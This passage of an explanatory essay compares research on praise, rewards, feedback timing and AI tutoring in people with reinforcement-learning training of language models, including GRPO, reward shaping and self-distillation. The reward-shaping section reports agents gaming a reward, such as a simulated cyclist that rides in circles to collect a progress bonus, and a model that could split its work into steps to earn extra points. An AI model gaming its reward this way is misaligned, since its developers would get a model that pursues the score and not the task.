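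The formulas for the two halves differ only by a constant, so the proof implies that they should have the same effect on average. The observed difference probably comes from practical details. Zhu and colleagues made several updates from each batch, so the later updates used attempts from a slightly older model, and they also divided by the length of each attempt.

When Zhu and colleagues trained on failures alone, performance fell after hundreds of steps, but it did not fall with the mixed version. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Penalties again preserved entropy and rewards reduced it. But for a model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, training with only rewards or only penalties damaged performance. Another model, Qwen3-8B-Base, learned to guess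 answers without reasoning when it trained only on right attempts, and its output broke down into garbled characters when it trained only on wrong ones. Lowering the probability of a bad answer raises the probability of other outputs, and after enough penalties some of those outputs are nonsense.

Tang and colleagues got the best results on Qwen2.5-7B-Math by giving right attempts half the usual weight relative to wrong ones, a much milder change than the cut to 0.1. *EAPO* (2026) found the same effects on entropy in open-ended question answering, where answers are not simply right or wrong. But more entropy is not always better. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports gains from increasing useful variety among successful attempts and reducing noise among failed ones.

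This asymmetry has little in common with the one in people. Discouraging comments hurt people's performance, and Mueller and Dweck's explanation depends on what children conclude about themselves. Penalties help these models keep alternative solutions because total probability is fixed, so the probability a penalized option loses goes to other options.

### Rewards learned from parents

Praise can also fail as a training signal because it tracks something other than the skill being trained. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, tested this with real parents' reactions. Parents rarely correct young children's grammar directly, but they respond in other ways that might show whether a sentence was well formed. Children get all these responses mixed together, so researchers cannot easily separate their effects, but they can train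 a language model on one type of response at a time.

The models were tiny versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with two layers. They first learned to predict parents' speech from CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children, using 100,000, 1 million or 10 million words. The researchers then labelled parents' responses automatically for four kinds of feedback:

- **Structural alignment:** the parent reuses the child's sentence pattern, as in "I eat" and "Mommy eats too".
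- **Communicative feedback:** the parent acknowledges the sentence ("okay") or asks for clarification ("what?").
- **Semantic contingency:** the parent's reply is close in meaning to what the child said.
- **Affective feedback:** the parent responds with warmth or approval, as in "that's amazing!"

For each kind of parental response, the researchers trained a reward model to predict the response from the child's sentence alone. They then used the model's scores as rewards for sentences that the small language models wrote. A sentence received a high affective reward if it resembled sentences that parents tend to respond to warmly.

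An automatic classifier judged whether the resulting sentences were grammatical. This table shows the change in the estimated probability of a grammatical sentence, compared with models that had no reward training:

| Reward | 1 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | +0.077 | +0.060 |
| Communicative feedback | +0.033 | +0.024 |
| Semantic contingency | −0.092 | −0.061 |
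| Affective feedback | −0.038 | −0.031 |

Rewarding what parents respond to warmly made the models' grammar slightly worse, by three to four percentage points. The models' sentences also became longer, which creates more chances for error, but the estimates adjust for length. Structural alignment probably worked because adults speak grammatically, so they can more easily reuse a child's pattern when it is correct. Semantic contingency may have backfired because parents often repeat a faulty sentence in corrected form. The correction keeps the meaning, so the faulty sentence gets a high score.

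The two parts of communicative feedback also had different effects. Rewarding sentences that were unlikely to prompt a "what?" improved grammar by 0.050 and 0.031 at the two sizes. Rewarding sentences likely to get an "okay" had an effect of 0.017 at both sizes, which could be due to chance. A parent's confusion is apparently more informative about grammar than a parent's agreement.

None of the four rewards reliably improved results on minimal-pair tests, which check whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an almost identical ungrammatical one. The models may have learned to favour safe constructions without learning more grammar. Samples from the structural-alignment models include "he is a turtle" and "i am a monkey". A reward that targeted grammar directly did improve the minimal-pair results, but its reward model was trained on sentences from those same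 tests. This shows that the method can work in principle, but not that ordinary feedback contains enough information.

The result is fairly clear evidence that praise, in the form of parents' warmth, is a poor guide to grammar, so training on it improves something else. The estimates are less certain than they look in the table, because all the models had the same design and software did the labelling. Another reason is that the reward models had learned from children's sentences but scored models that had learned from adults' speech.

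The study cannot show what praise does for a child. The models never read "that's amazing!". Training only adjusted their weights according to a predicted score. A child may enjoy the remark and want to keep talking, and so hear and practise more language. The experiment did not include this process, so its results are no reason for parents to be less warm.

### Praise, tips and threats in prompts

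Praise does become part of a model's input when a user puts it in a prompt. Controlled tests have found no dependable benefit from offering a chatbot a tip or threatening it, although both became popular tricks and users reported successes.

In *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 hard science questions, 100 times for each wording. Some prompts began with "Please answer" and others with "I order you to answer". Across the whole set, the wording made a significant difference in only one of six comparisons. On single questions, it changed GPT-4o's accuracy by as much as 61 percentage points in one direction and 63 in the other. Anyone who tests a wording on a few questions can therefore easily find a large improvement. The same group's *Prompting Science Report 3* (2025) tested offers of money and threats, including a tip of a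 trillion dollars and a threat to kick a puppy. These also generally had no significant effect overall but large effects on particular questions.

Research on rudeness shows how unstable such findings are. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, reported that GPT-4o got 84.8% of 50 questions right after very rude prompts and 80.8% after very polite ones, a difference of two questions. When Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in a second paper called *Mind Your Tone*, ran the 50 questions again, the figures were 82.6% and 82.2%. They also tried 570 questions from 57 subjects and added flattery and threats:

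| Model | Flattery | Neutral | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 81.3% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 78.1% | 82.4% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8% | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% | 70.9% | 64.2% |

Threats lowered GPT-5 nano's score by 11 points and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by about one. But the neutral prompts had no added text, while the flattery and threats were several sentences long, so the prompts differed in length as well as tone.

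Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, therefore made the added text about equally long in every tone and told the models to reason step by step. Accuracy then varied by less than three percentage points across seven tones in each of the same four models. GPT-5 nano scored 86.9% with threatening wording and 86.4% with neutral wording. The large losses disappeared, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of equal lengths from that of written reasoning.

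Answer length still varied a lot. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite averaged 2,195 tokens after a polite request and 1,222 after a neutral one. Tone may not be the reason, because the neutral text asked for "the single letter" of the right option and the polite text did not. The rude text also ruled out "any extra text".

If there is a general pattern, rude prompts do slightly worse. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared very rude prompts with neutral or very polite ones on GPT, Gemini and Llama models. The very rude prompts did worse in 27 of 36 comparisons, but few of the differences were statistically significant, and none of the significant ones were for Gemini.

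These experiments mostly used small or older models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest current ones. But they show that a prompt can change a model's answer without acting as an incentive. The wording of a threat may improve a model's answer to one question and worsen its answer to another. Clear instructions had a more consistent effect. When Meincke and colleagues removed the sentence specifying the answer format, the share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly all 100 times fell by 8.6 percentage points. Replacing "Please" with "I order you" did not change that share.

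## Extra rewards and the loss of interest

Stickers, sweets and prizes can get a pupil to do a task, but they may leave the pupil less interested in it once the rewards stop. Teachers use them widely. In a survey described by the American Federation of Teachers, a union, 70% of young adults said their elementary school teachers had given out candy as a reward.

Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when people do something for its own sake, out of interest, enjoyment or curiosity, and extrinsic when they do it to get something else. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) traces the idea to play and exploration, which behaviourists found hard to explain because nobody seemed to be rewarding this behaviour.

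### The nursery-school experiment

In 1973 the psychologists Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. According to the review *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, they picked roughly the half of the children who had shown the most interest. Each child then drew for an experimenter for about six minutes, in one of three groups:

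- **Expected award:** the experimenter showed the child a "Good Player" certificate and promised it in return for drawing.
- **Unexpected award:** the child got the same certificate but heard about it only after drawing.
- **No award:** the child just drew.

One to two weeks later, teachers put the pens out again during free play, with no awards on offer. The children who had expected an award spent 8.6% of their time drawing, compared with 16.7% for those who got no award and 18.1% for those who got an unexpected one. Since the unexpected award did not reduce drawing, the cause was probably drawing in order to get an award, rather than receiving one.

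### The dispute over the averages

Many similar experiments followed. In the usual design, the experimenter ends the rewards, leaves people alone with the task and some other things to do, and times how long they keep doing the task. This time is called the free-choice measure. Some experimenters also ask people how interesting they found the task.

In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled this research and concluded that rewards do not reduce intrinsic motivation overall. Teachers, they wrote, had "no reason to resist implementing incentive systems in the classroom". Edward Deci, who had first reported the effect in people in 1971, disagreed. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, summarise the meta-analysis of 128 experiments that they published in reply in 1999. They object that the 1994 analysis mixed interesting tasks with boring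 ones, included measurements taken while rewards were still on offer, used unsuitable control groups and discarded about 20% of the effects as outliers. They discarded about 4% themselves. Their results for interesting tasks were:

| Reward | Example | Effect on free choice (*d*) | Effect on reported interest (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | Hearing that one did well | +0.33 | +0.31 |
| Unexpected prize | A certificate announced afterwards | +0.01 | +0.05 |
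| Prize not tied to the task | Payment for turning up | −0.14 | +0.21 |
| Prize for taking part | A certificate for drawing | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Prize for finishing | $1 for each puzzle solved in time | −0.44 | −0.17 |
| Prize for doing well | $3 for a good performance | −0.28 | −0.01 |

Expected prizes reduced the time people chose to spend on the task much more than they reduced the interest people reported. The loss also lasted. The effect of prizes on children was between −0.40 and −0.53 whether experimenters tested the children immediately, a few days later or at least a week later, so brief disappointment that the prizes had stopped can't fully explain it.

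Eleven experiments directly compared interesting and dull tasks on the free-choice measure. Prizes had an effect of −0.68 on interesting tasks and +0.18 on dull ones, though the second figure could be due to chance. This makes sense, since a pupil who finds a task dull has little interest to lose.

The largest loss, −0.88, came from six experiments in which prizes depended on performance and some people got less than the full prize. Deci and colleagues stress this figure because rewards outside laboratories often work that way. But the control groups in these experiments got no feedback, whereas people who got a small prize could tell from it that they had done badly. In three other experiments, the control group got the same negative feedback without a prize, and the prize made no significant difference. The −0.88 may therefore mostly measure discouragement.

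Cameron's side kept its main conclusion, which Eisenberger and Cameron had argued in *Detrimental Effects of Reward*, that harm occurs only under "highly restricted, easily avoidable conditions". Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) reported a new meta-analysis in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, in which rewards increased interest in dull tasks. Cameron had mentioned such an analysis in an earlier commentary, and Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001) replied in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* that it seemed to repeat the errors of the previous three meta-analyses.

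The two sides disagree less about the data than their papers' titles suggest. Cameron and colleagues also found harm when people expect a prize for an interesting task and get it largely regardless of how well they do. The sides disagree mainly about prizes for good performance, which Cameron's group found harmless or helpful.

The experiments are also narrow. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* points out that nearly all of them measured persistence at simple tasks, such as puzzles and drawing. The experiments are therefore good evidence against paying children to do what they already enjoy, but weaker evidence about paying them for a year of spelling tests.

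Interest also differs from performance. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) combined 183 samples from schools, workplaces and sport, with over 212,000 people. Intrinsic motivation had a correlation of 0.21 to 0.45 with performance, accounting for 4% to 20% of the differences in performance between people. It predicted the quality of work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted the quantity. When incentives depended directly on performance, intrinsic motivation mattered less but still mattered. Cerasoli and colleagues conclude that incentives and intrinsic motivation are not necessarily opposed. These findings are mostly correlations, and people may also enjoy a task more because they are good at it.

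### Losing control or changing one's mind about the reason

Deci and Ryan explain the loss through cognitive evaluation theory, which holds that people need to feel competent and to feel that they choose their own actions. A reward can affect both feelings. A prize for doing well increases people's interest by showing them that they are competent, but it also reduces their interest by putting pressure on them. A prize just for taking part adds pressure without showing them that they are competent. The theory also predicts that how a reward is given will matter. In five experiments, praise increased interest when the experimenter was informative (0.66) and reduced it when the experimenter was controlling (−0.44).

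Lepper and colleagues proposed a different explanation, overjustification. People partly infer their own motives from their circumstances. A child who draws without a reward can conclude "I draw because I like it", but a certificate adds a second sufficient reason. The child may then conclude "I drew to get the certificate", a reason that no longer applies when no certificate is offered.

Both accounts predict that expected prizes will do harm and unexpected ones will not, so the nursery-school result does not favour either. The results on manner fit Deci and Ryan's account better, though they come from only a few experiments. *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation More Smoke Than Fire* (2013), a sceptical review, lists other theories, some of which predict a loss of interest and others a gain under certain conditions.

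### What happens when a model's rewards stop

The experiments measured what people chose to do in their free time after the rewards had stopped. A model in training has no free time, so the experiments do not support the conclusion that rewarding it for correct answers will make it care less about being correct.

When developers stop rewarding a model, they normally stop training it too, so its weights stay the same. A model that earned a reward of 1 for each correct sum goes on doing sums for users, although nothing scores them. If training continued with a reward of 0 for every attempt, all the advantages in GRPO would be 0. Only the penalty for moving away from the starting model, if the developers used one, would still change the weights. That penalty could gradually undo the training, but it would not move the model past its starting point. This fading of a trained habit differs from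 the effect on the children who had expected an award, who drew only about half as much as children who had never been offered one.

The two explanations also have no counterpart in the update, because its formula has no term for feeling controlled or for the model's beliefs about why it wrote an answer.

The shared vocabulary adds to the confusion, because "intrinsic motivation" has a technical meaning in RL. It is a reward that the agent computes for itself, usually to encourage exploration when rewards for the task are rare. One simple version gives a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations:

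total reward = task reward + β / √N(s)

Here N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in situation *s*, and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Another version rewards the agent for reaching situations it predicted badly. This can leave the agent stuck in front of a screen of random static, because static never becomes predictable.

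Adding a task reward does not change this formula, but it can produce something that looks like lost interest. Suppose one agent visits a room 100 times because of a task reward, and another visits it four times without one. If the task reward then stops and training continues, the first agent's bonus for the room is about 0.1 and the second's is about 0.45, so the first has less reason to go back. The cause is familiarity, since an agent that had visited 100 times without a task reward would have the same low bonus. In the nursery school, by contrast, all three groups had a similar drawing session.

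### When an added reward changes the best behaviour

An extra reward can cause a different problem in RL while it is still being given, because it can change which policy receives the most total reward. Similarly, a pupil who gets a pizza for every five books may switch to very short books, whether or not the pupil still enjoys reading.

Reward shaping, a term borrowed from behavioural psychology, means adding rewards for progress. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward each time it turned back towards the goal.

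Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to avoid this. They give every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and reward each move from *s* to *s′* by the change:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 they count fully, and the extra reward is the new potential minus the old one.

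Klassen (2016), in slides also called *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a small example. A cyclist is on a road with four positions. Each move between positions costs 1, and the move from position 4 to the goal earns 100. We can compare a flat bonus of 3 for each move forward with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions:

| Move | No bonus | Flat bonus | Potential |
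|---|---|---|---|
| Forward one position | −1 | −1 + 3 = +2 | −1 + 3 = +2 |
| Back one position | −1 | −1 | −1 − 3 = −4 |
| Forward and back | −2 | +1 | −2 |

With the flat bonus, the cyclist earns 1 each time it goes forward and back. Riding straight to the goal from position 1 earns 3 × 2 + 100 = 106, so the cyclist earns more by making 107 round trips, and it can keep making them forever. With potentials, each round trip earns −2, the same as with no bonus.

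This holds for any loop. In a loop through positions A, B and C, the extra rewards add up to

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

On a route that does not return to its start, the bonuses add up to the last potential minus the first. All routes between the same two points therefore get the same total bonus, so the best route without the bonus is still the best with it. Ng and colleagues proved that this form of reward never changes which policies are best, and that no other form can guarantee this without further knowledge of the task.

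A good potential can make learning much easier. Ideally, the potential at each position equals the most reward the agent can still earn from there. On this road, those values are 97, 98, 99 and 100, and 0 at the goal. A move forward from position 1 then earns −1 + 98 − 97 = 0, and a move back from position 2 earns −1 + 97 − 98 = −2. The cyclist learns immediately that turning back is a mistake, without having to reach the goal first. Developers rarely know these values in advance, so they estimate them, for example from the distance to the goal. A poor estimate may slow learning, but it does not change which route is best.

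The same idea can stop a model from earning extra points by splitting its work into more steps. A developer could use the estimated chance of reaching the right answer as the potential. If a faulty step lowers that chance from 6/8 to 1/8, the step earns −5/8. Splitting a correct step in two earns nothing extra, because the changes still add up to the same total. The potential must be the same for every finished answer, right or wrong, or the bonus could favour some answers over others. The bonus helps only if the training procedure credits steps separately. GRPO with a single total reward per attempt would gain nothing, because every attempt at a question would get the same total bonus and subtracting the group mean would remove it.

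### Narrowing and forgetting

Reward training can also damage abilities that a model gained in pretraining. This is another possible counterpart to the nursery school children's loss of interest in drawing, though they presumably kept the ability to draw.

One kind of damage is narrowing, in which a model keeps using a few successful methods and loses others. Verma's small models narrowed in this way, and in 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found the effect more widely. Models trained with verifiable rewards solved more problems than their starting models on the first attempt, but the starting models solved more when both had hundreds of attempts.

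However, solving a problem once in hundreds of attempts is weak evidence of ability. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.999²⁵⁶). In 2025 Xumeng Wen and colleagues therefore counted a correct answer only if another model judged its reasoning to be correct too. By this measure, the reward-trained model kept its lead on AIME even with many attempts.

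The amount and type of training also affect narrowing. Nvidia researchers reported in 2025 that a small model trained for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks learned to solve some problems that it had failed at every attempt before the training. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, learning only from wrong attempts avoided the narrowing that came from learning only from right ones. So narrowing is a risk, but some ways of using rewards avoid most of it.

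The other kind of damage is forgetting, in which training on one subject makes a model worse at others. This can happen because an update that improves chemistry answers may change weights that the model also uses for programming. The 2026 evidence on GRPO is fairly reassuring. Adhinarta and colleagues found no average loss in other domains after training on chemistry, and Hübotter and colleagues found only a small loss on tests of general abilities.

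Imitation may cause more forgetting than rewards do. In 2025 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues taught models new tasks with RL and with supervised fine-tuning. When both methods had reached similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained with RL had lost less of their earlier ability. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point on the new task. RL tended to move it less, probably because the model learns from its own attempts, which are already likely under its current policy. If rewards themselves caused the forgetting, we would expect the models trained with RL to have forgotten more.

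### What a true crowding-out effect would look like

To show that rewards crowd out a model's own inclinations, researchers would need to measure choices as well as abilities. An experiment modelled on the nursery school could go as follows:

1. Offer a model a free choice between several tasks, such as writing a poem or solving a puzzle, and record how often it chooses poems.
2. Make three copies. Train one to write poems with rewards, train another to imitate the same poems without rewards, and leave the third alone.
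3. Offer all three copies the free choice again, with no rewards and no mention of them.
4. Test how well each copy writes poems when asked.

Crowding out would mean that the rewarded copy chose poems less often than both other copies but still wrote them just as well. If it also wrote worse poems, forgetting could explain the result. If the copy that only imitated poems avoided them just as much, the cause would be the practice, not the reward. The model should be rewarded only for poems it was asked to write, because rewarding it for choosing poems would directly train the choice that the experiment is meant to measure.

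A second version could keep the weights fixed and use the model's context to promise it a prize before it writes a poem. Another copy would be told about the prize only afterwards, as in the unexpected-award group. If only the copy that was promised the prize later wrote fewer poems, the result would match the children's behaviour more closely. But models are trained on a lot of human writing, including accounts of people who lost interest in a hobby once they were paid for it, so the model might only be imitating those accounts.

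The studies of narrowing and forgetting do not settle whether extra rewards reduce a model's interest in a task. Shenfeld and colleagues compared training with and without rewards, but they measured how well the models performed the tasks they were given, not which tasks the models would choose.

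## Timing, frequency and difficulty

A teacher who watches pupils practise can easily misjudge how much they are learning. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) distinguishes performance, which is what people can do during practice or just after it, from learning, which is a lasting change that shows up later or on different tasks. Some ways of practising improve one and harm the other.

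In a 2007 experiment by Rohrer and Taylor, students learned to calculate the volumes of four kinds of solid. One group finished all the problems on one solid before starting the next, and the other got the same problems in mixed order. During practice, the first group solved 89% of the problems and the mixed group solved 60%. On a test a week later, the first group solved 20% and the mixed group solved 63%. Mixed practice probably helped because students had to work out which formula each problem needed, as they did on the test.

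Rereading a text has a similar weakness. Soderstrom and Bjork describe students who read short passages and then either reread them or wrote down what they remembered. After five minutes, the rereaders recalled more. After two days and after a week, the students who had tested themselves recalled more, even though they had initially remembered only about 70% of the passage and nobody had corrected them. People tend to judge study methods by short-term performance. In one survey, 93% of students thought that studying something all at once works better than spacing it out, but hundreds of experiments have found the reverse.

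A study that measures results only during practice may therefore overrate feedback that helps people at the time.

### Feedback on every attempt

In 1984 Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter reviewed research on how people learn movement skills and proposed what became known as the guidance hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, feedback after every attempt steers learners towards the right movement, but they may come to depend on it and never learn to notice their own errors. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite write in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* that feedback helps learners when they use it to reduce error but harms them when they rely on it. If the hypothesis is right, people who get feedback less often should do worse during practice but better once the feedback stops.

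Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, tested this for the US Army, which trains soldiers to shoot with plenty of feedback and then sends them to places with little. In one experiment, 72 students moved a slide along a track 140 times, trying to take exactly one second. They saw their times on a graph, either after every trial or in summaries of 5, 10 or 15 trials. Longer summaries made practice worse. The average bias was 22 milliseconds with feedback after every trial and 52 with summaries of 15. Ten minutes later, without feedback, the groups did not differ reliably. After two days the order had reversed, with a bias of about 26 milliseconds for the longest summaries and 51 for feedback after every trial. (One sentence in their results assigns these two figures the other way round, but their discussion and abstract support this order.)

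In their other main comparison, some students got feedback on a third of 102 trials and others got it on all of them. Two days later, the difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from chance. The report's summary nevertheless lists less frequent feedback as improving retention. The best-known support for that claim came two years later, when Winstein and Schmidt gave feedback often at first and then less and less, averaging half the trials. Their learners did better a day later than people who had received feedback on every trial.

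The reversal became a textbook principle, but the pooled evidence for it is weak. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, combined 61 papers with 2,228 participants. They found no significant effect of less frequent feedback at any point, and no significant change between practice and later tests. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, which probably covers many of the same experiments, puts the benefit of less frequent feedback at 0.06 soon after practice and 0.21 after a delay. The difference is in the predicted direction, but chance could easily explain it (*p* = 0.47). That analysis found 74 suitable articles but could get usable data from only 37 studies. A meta-analysis by Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) also did not confirm the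 reversal as a general effect.

The frequency of feedback may still make a difference. McKay and colleagues describe the experiments as severely underpowered, meaning that most had too few participants to detect a realistic effect. Some individual results favor more frequent feedback, and others favor less. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people learned to coordinate their arm joints using sounds as feedback, and those who heard the sounds on every trial did better on later tests than those who heard them on half. *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning* compared four frequencies on a balance task and found an improvement only in the group with feedback on 67% of trials. The researchers took this as support for the guidance hypothesis, but finding an improvement in only one group doesn't show that this group improved more than the others.

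### Immediate or delayed feedback

Kulik and Kulik (1988) reviewed 53 studies and found that the best timing for feedback depended on the setting. Immediate feedback usually worked better with real classroom quizzes, while delayed feedback usually worked better in experiments where people learned the answers to test questions. Smith and Kimball (2010) note in *Learning from Feedback* that delayed feedback worked better in seven of the eight studies in that review that used multiple-choice tests and waited five to seven days before the final test.

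At least two things could explain the difference. A pupil may never look at feedback that arrives a week late, whereas an experimenter can make sure people read it. Some of the classroom studies also varied more than the timing. Butler, Karpicke and Roediger (2007) point out that most of the support for one popular type of immediate feedback came from comparisons in which students in one group also kept trying until they got the right answer, so the extra attempts could have produced the benefit.

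When students do read late feedback, it may help by reminding them of the material after they have started to forget it. Learning and the Brain's *Sooner or Later* describes an experiment by Hillary Mullet and colleagues in which college students got the same feedback on maths homework either immediately or a week later. Those who waited did better in the final exam, although students strongly preferred immediate feedback and some thought the delay was harming them.

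The largest test of feedback timing, *ManyClasses 1* (2021), found no general difference between giving feedback on assignments immediately and giving it a few days later. Researchers randomly varied the timing within 38 college classes, with about 2,081 students according to Campus Technology's *Indiana U Researchers Create New Model for Studying Student Learning at Scale* (2021). The estimated effect on later assessments was 0.002, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05. None of 40 features of the classes and students reliably changed the effect, though there were hints that delay may help slightly in some kinds of class, of which the study included too few to be sure. In medical education, *Timing's not everything* (2024) likewise found no difference between feedback after each question and feedback after a block of questions.

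Feedback may help less when it interrupts people. Swart, Nielen and Sikkema-de Jong (2019), in *Supporting learning from text*, found an average benefit of 0.35 from feedback on reading, over 104 comparisons. Feedback was more effective directly after reading than during it. It seems reasonable for teachers to return homework whenever is practical and to make sure that pupils read the feedback.

### When an AI does the practice

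Constant help may be a bigger problem when it can supply the whole answer. In 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school, which they published as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). There were four 90-minute maths sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam on the topic without any help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of help during practice:

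| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with textbook group | Exam score, compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | | |
| GPT Base, an ordinary chat window with GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor, the same model with instructions to give teachers' hints and withhold the answer | 127% higher | no significant difference |

These are relative changes, so a loss of 17% would take a pupil from 60 marks to about 50. Many pupils simply asked GPT Base for the answer, and its answers were wrong about half the time. They did not notice the harm and reported learning about as much as the textbook group.

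Perhaps more surprisingly, GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, yet pupils learned no more than they would have from a textbook. The practice scores alone would have made it look like a great success.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and a better one would make fewer mistakes. That would probably raise practice scores further, but pupils who copy correct answers would still get little practice at finding them. A more important limitation is that each exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment measured how well pupils could work without help that day and gives little evidence of what they remembered a month later.

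### Training a model to do without the critic

A model can have a similar problem when it improves its answers with feedback and then has to answer without any. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered a question, a much larger model criticised the answer, and the small model tried again. The most obvious way to train the small model is to reward both answers, which is called multi-turn training. But users normally want a good first answer and don't supply a critique, so Song and colleagues measured accuracy on the first answer alone.

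Multi-turn training improved first answers, but on most tasks no more than ordinary GRPO without critiques, so the critiques had mostly taught the model to use critiques. On logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, first-answer accuracy rose from 5.8% to 35.2% with critiques and to 37.3% without them.

Song and colleagues tried two remedies. In self-distillation, the procedure takes the revised answer and trains the model to give it in reply to the original question, as if there had been no critique. This differs from SDPO, which rescores the old attempt and uses no reward for the revision. The choice of baseline is important here. Suppose one of eight first answers is right and the critiques lead to eight correct revisions. If the baseline is the average reward of the revisions, every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0 and the model learns nothing from a perfect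 set of examples. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first answers:

A = reward of the revised answer − mean reward of the first answers = 1 − 0.125 = +0.875

The advantage shrinks to zero only when the model already answers correctly without help.

The other remedy, feedback modeling, trains the model to predict the critic's words from the question and the answer, while also training it on the usual rewards. The model can then learn from every critique, even when both answers fail. It can also write its own critiques later, although the benefit of repeated self-criticism levelled off after a few rounds.

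This table gives the accuracy of first answers:

| Task | Before training | GRPO, no critiques | Multi-turn GRPO | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary matrix puzzles | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest path puzzles | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
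| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

The remedies helped a lot on two of the puzzles and a little in maths, where the test problems came from a different collection than the training problems. Both remedies still beat GRPO in maths, whereas SDPO had failed to improve on unseen coding problems. The content of the critiques also mattered, since self-distillation worked less well when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. But because the critic was much larger than the learner, some of the gain may come from the critic's knowledge rather than from the criticism itself.

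As with the Turkish pupils, the model's success with help was a poor guide to its success without it. But the pupils who had GPT Base ended up doing worse than those who never had it, while the model given multi-turn training did about as well on most tasks as one trained without critiques. One likely reason is that the model always had to attempt the question before it saw a critique, and training rewarded that attempt as well, whereas a pupil could ask for the answer without trying first.

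Another result seems to fit the guidance hypothesis but probably has a different cause. Liu, Noroozi and Madhow (2026), in *MASS*, tested OPSD, a form of self-distillation from worked solutions. When the self-teacher saw the whole solution, accuracy rose quickly and then fell, all within 250 training steps. Their method instead hides random parts of the solution several times and averages the self-teacher's predictions. With Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on three competitions was 61.2% before training, 62.7% with full solutions and 67.7% with the averaged predictions.

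The method seems to work by allowing for other correct solutions, rather than by giving the model less help. Hiding parts of the solution once barely weakened the self-teacher's preference for the particular solution it had seen. Only averaging several partly hidden versions weakened that preference substantially. The method does not depend on the model learning to detect its own errors.

### Delay counted in decisions

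The clock time between an answer and its reward does not affect the weight update. The GRPO formula has no term for time. A unit test that takes a week to run produces the same update as one that takes a second, provided the weights have not changed in the meantime. If training has continued, the attempt comes from an older version of the model, which causes the same off-policy problems as reusing attempts. So a delay can matter, depending on how many updates have taken place since the attempt.

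The number of decisions between an action and its reward matters much more. Suppose a task takes *n* steps, the model gets each right 90% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. When a given step is right, the attempt still succeeds only if the other *n* − 1 steps are right too, which happens 66% of the time for 5 steps (0.9⁴), 14% for 20 and 0.6% for 50. In the 50-step task, the attempt nearly always fails even when a given step is right, so the reward provides very little information about that step.

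Some RL methods also apply a discount factor per decision. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 decisions away counts for 37% of its value, and one 1,000 decisions away counts for 0.004%. GRPO has no such discount.

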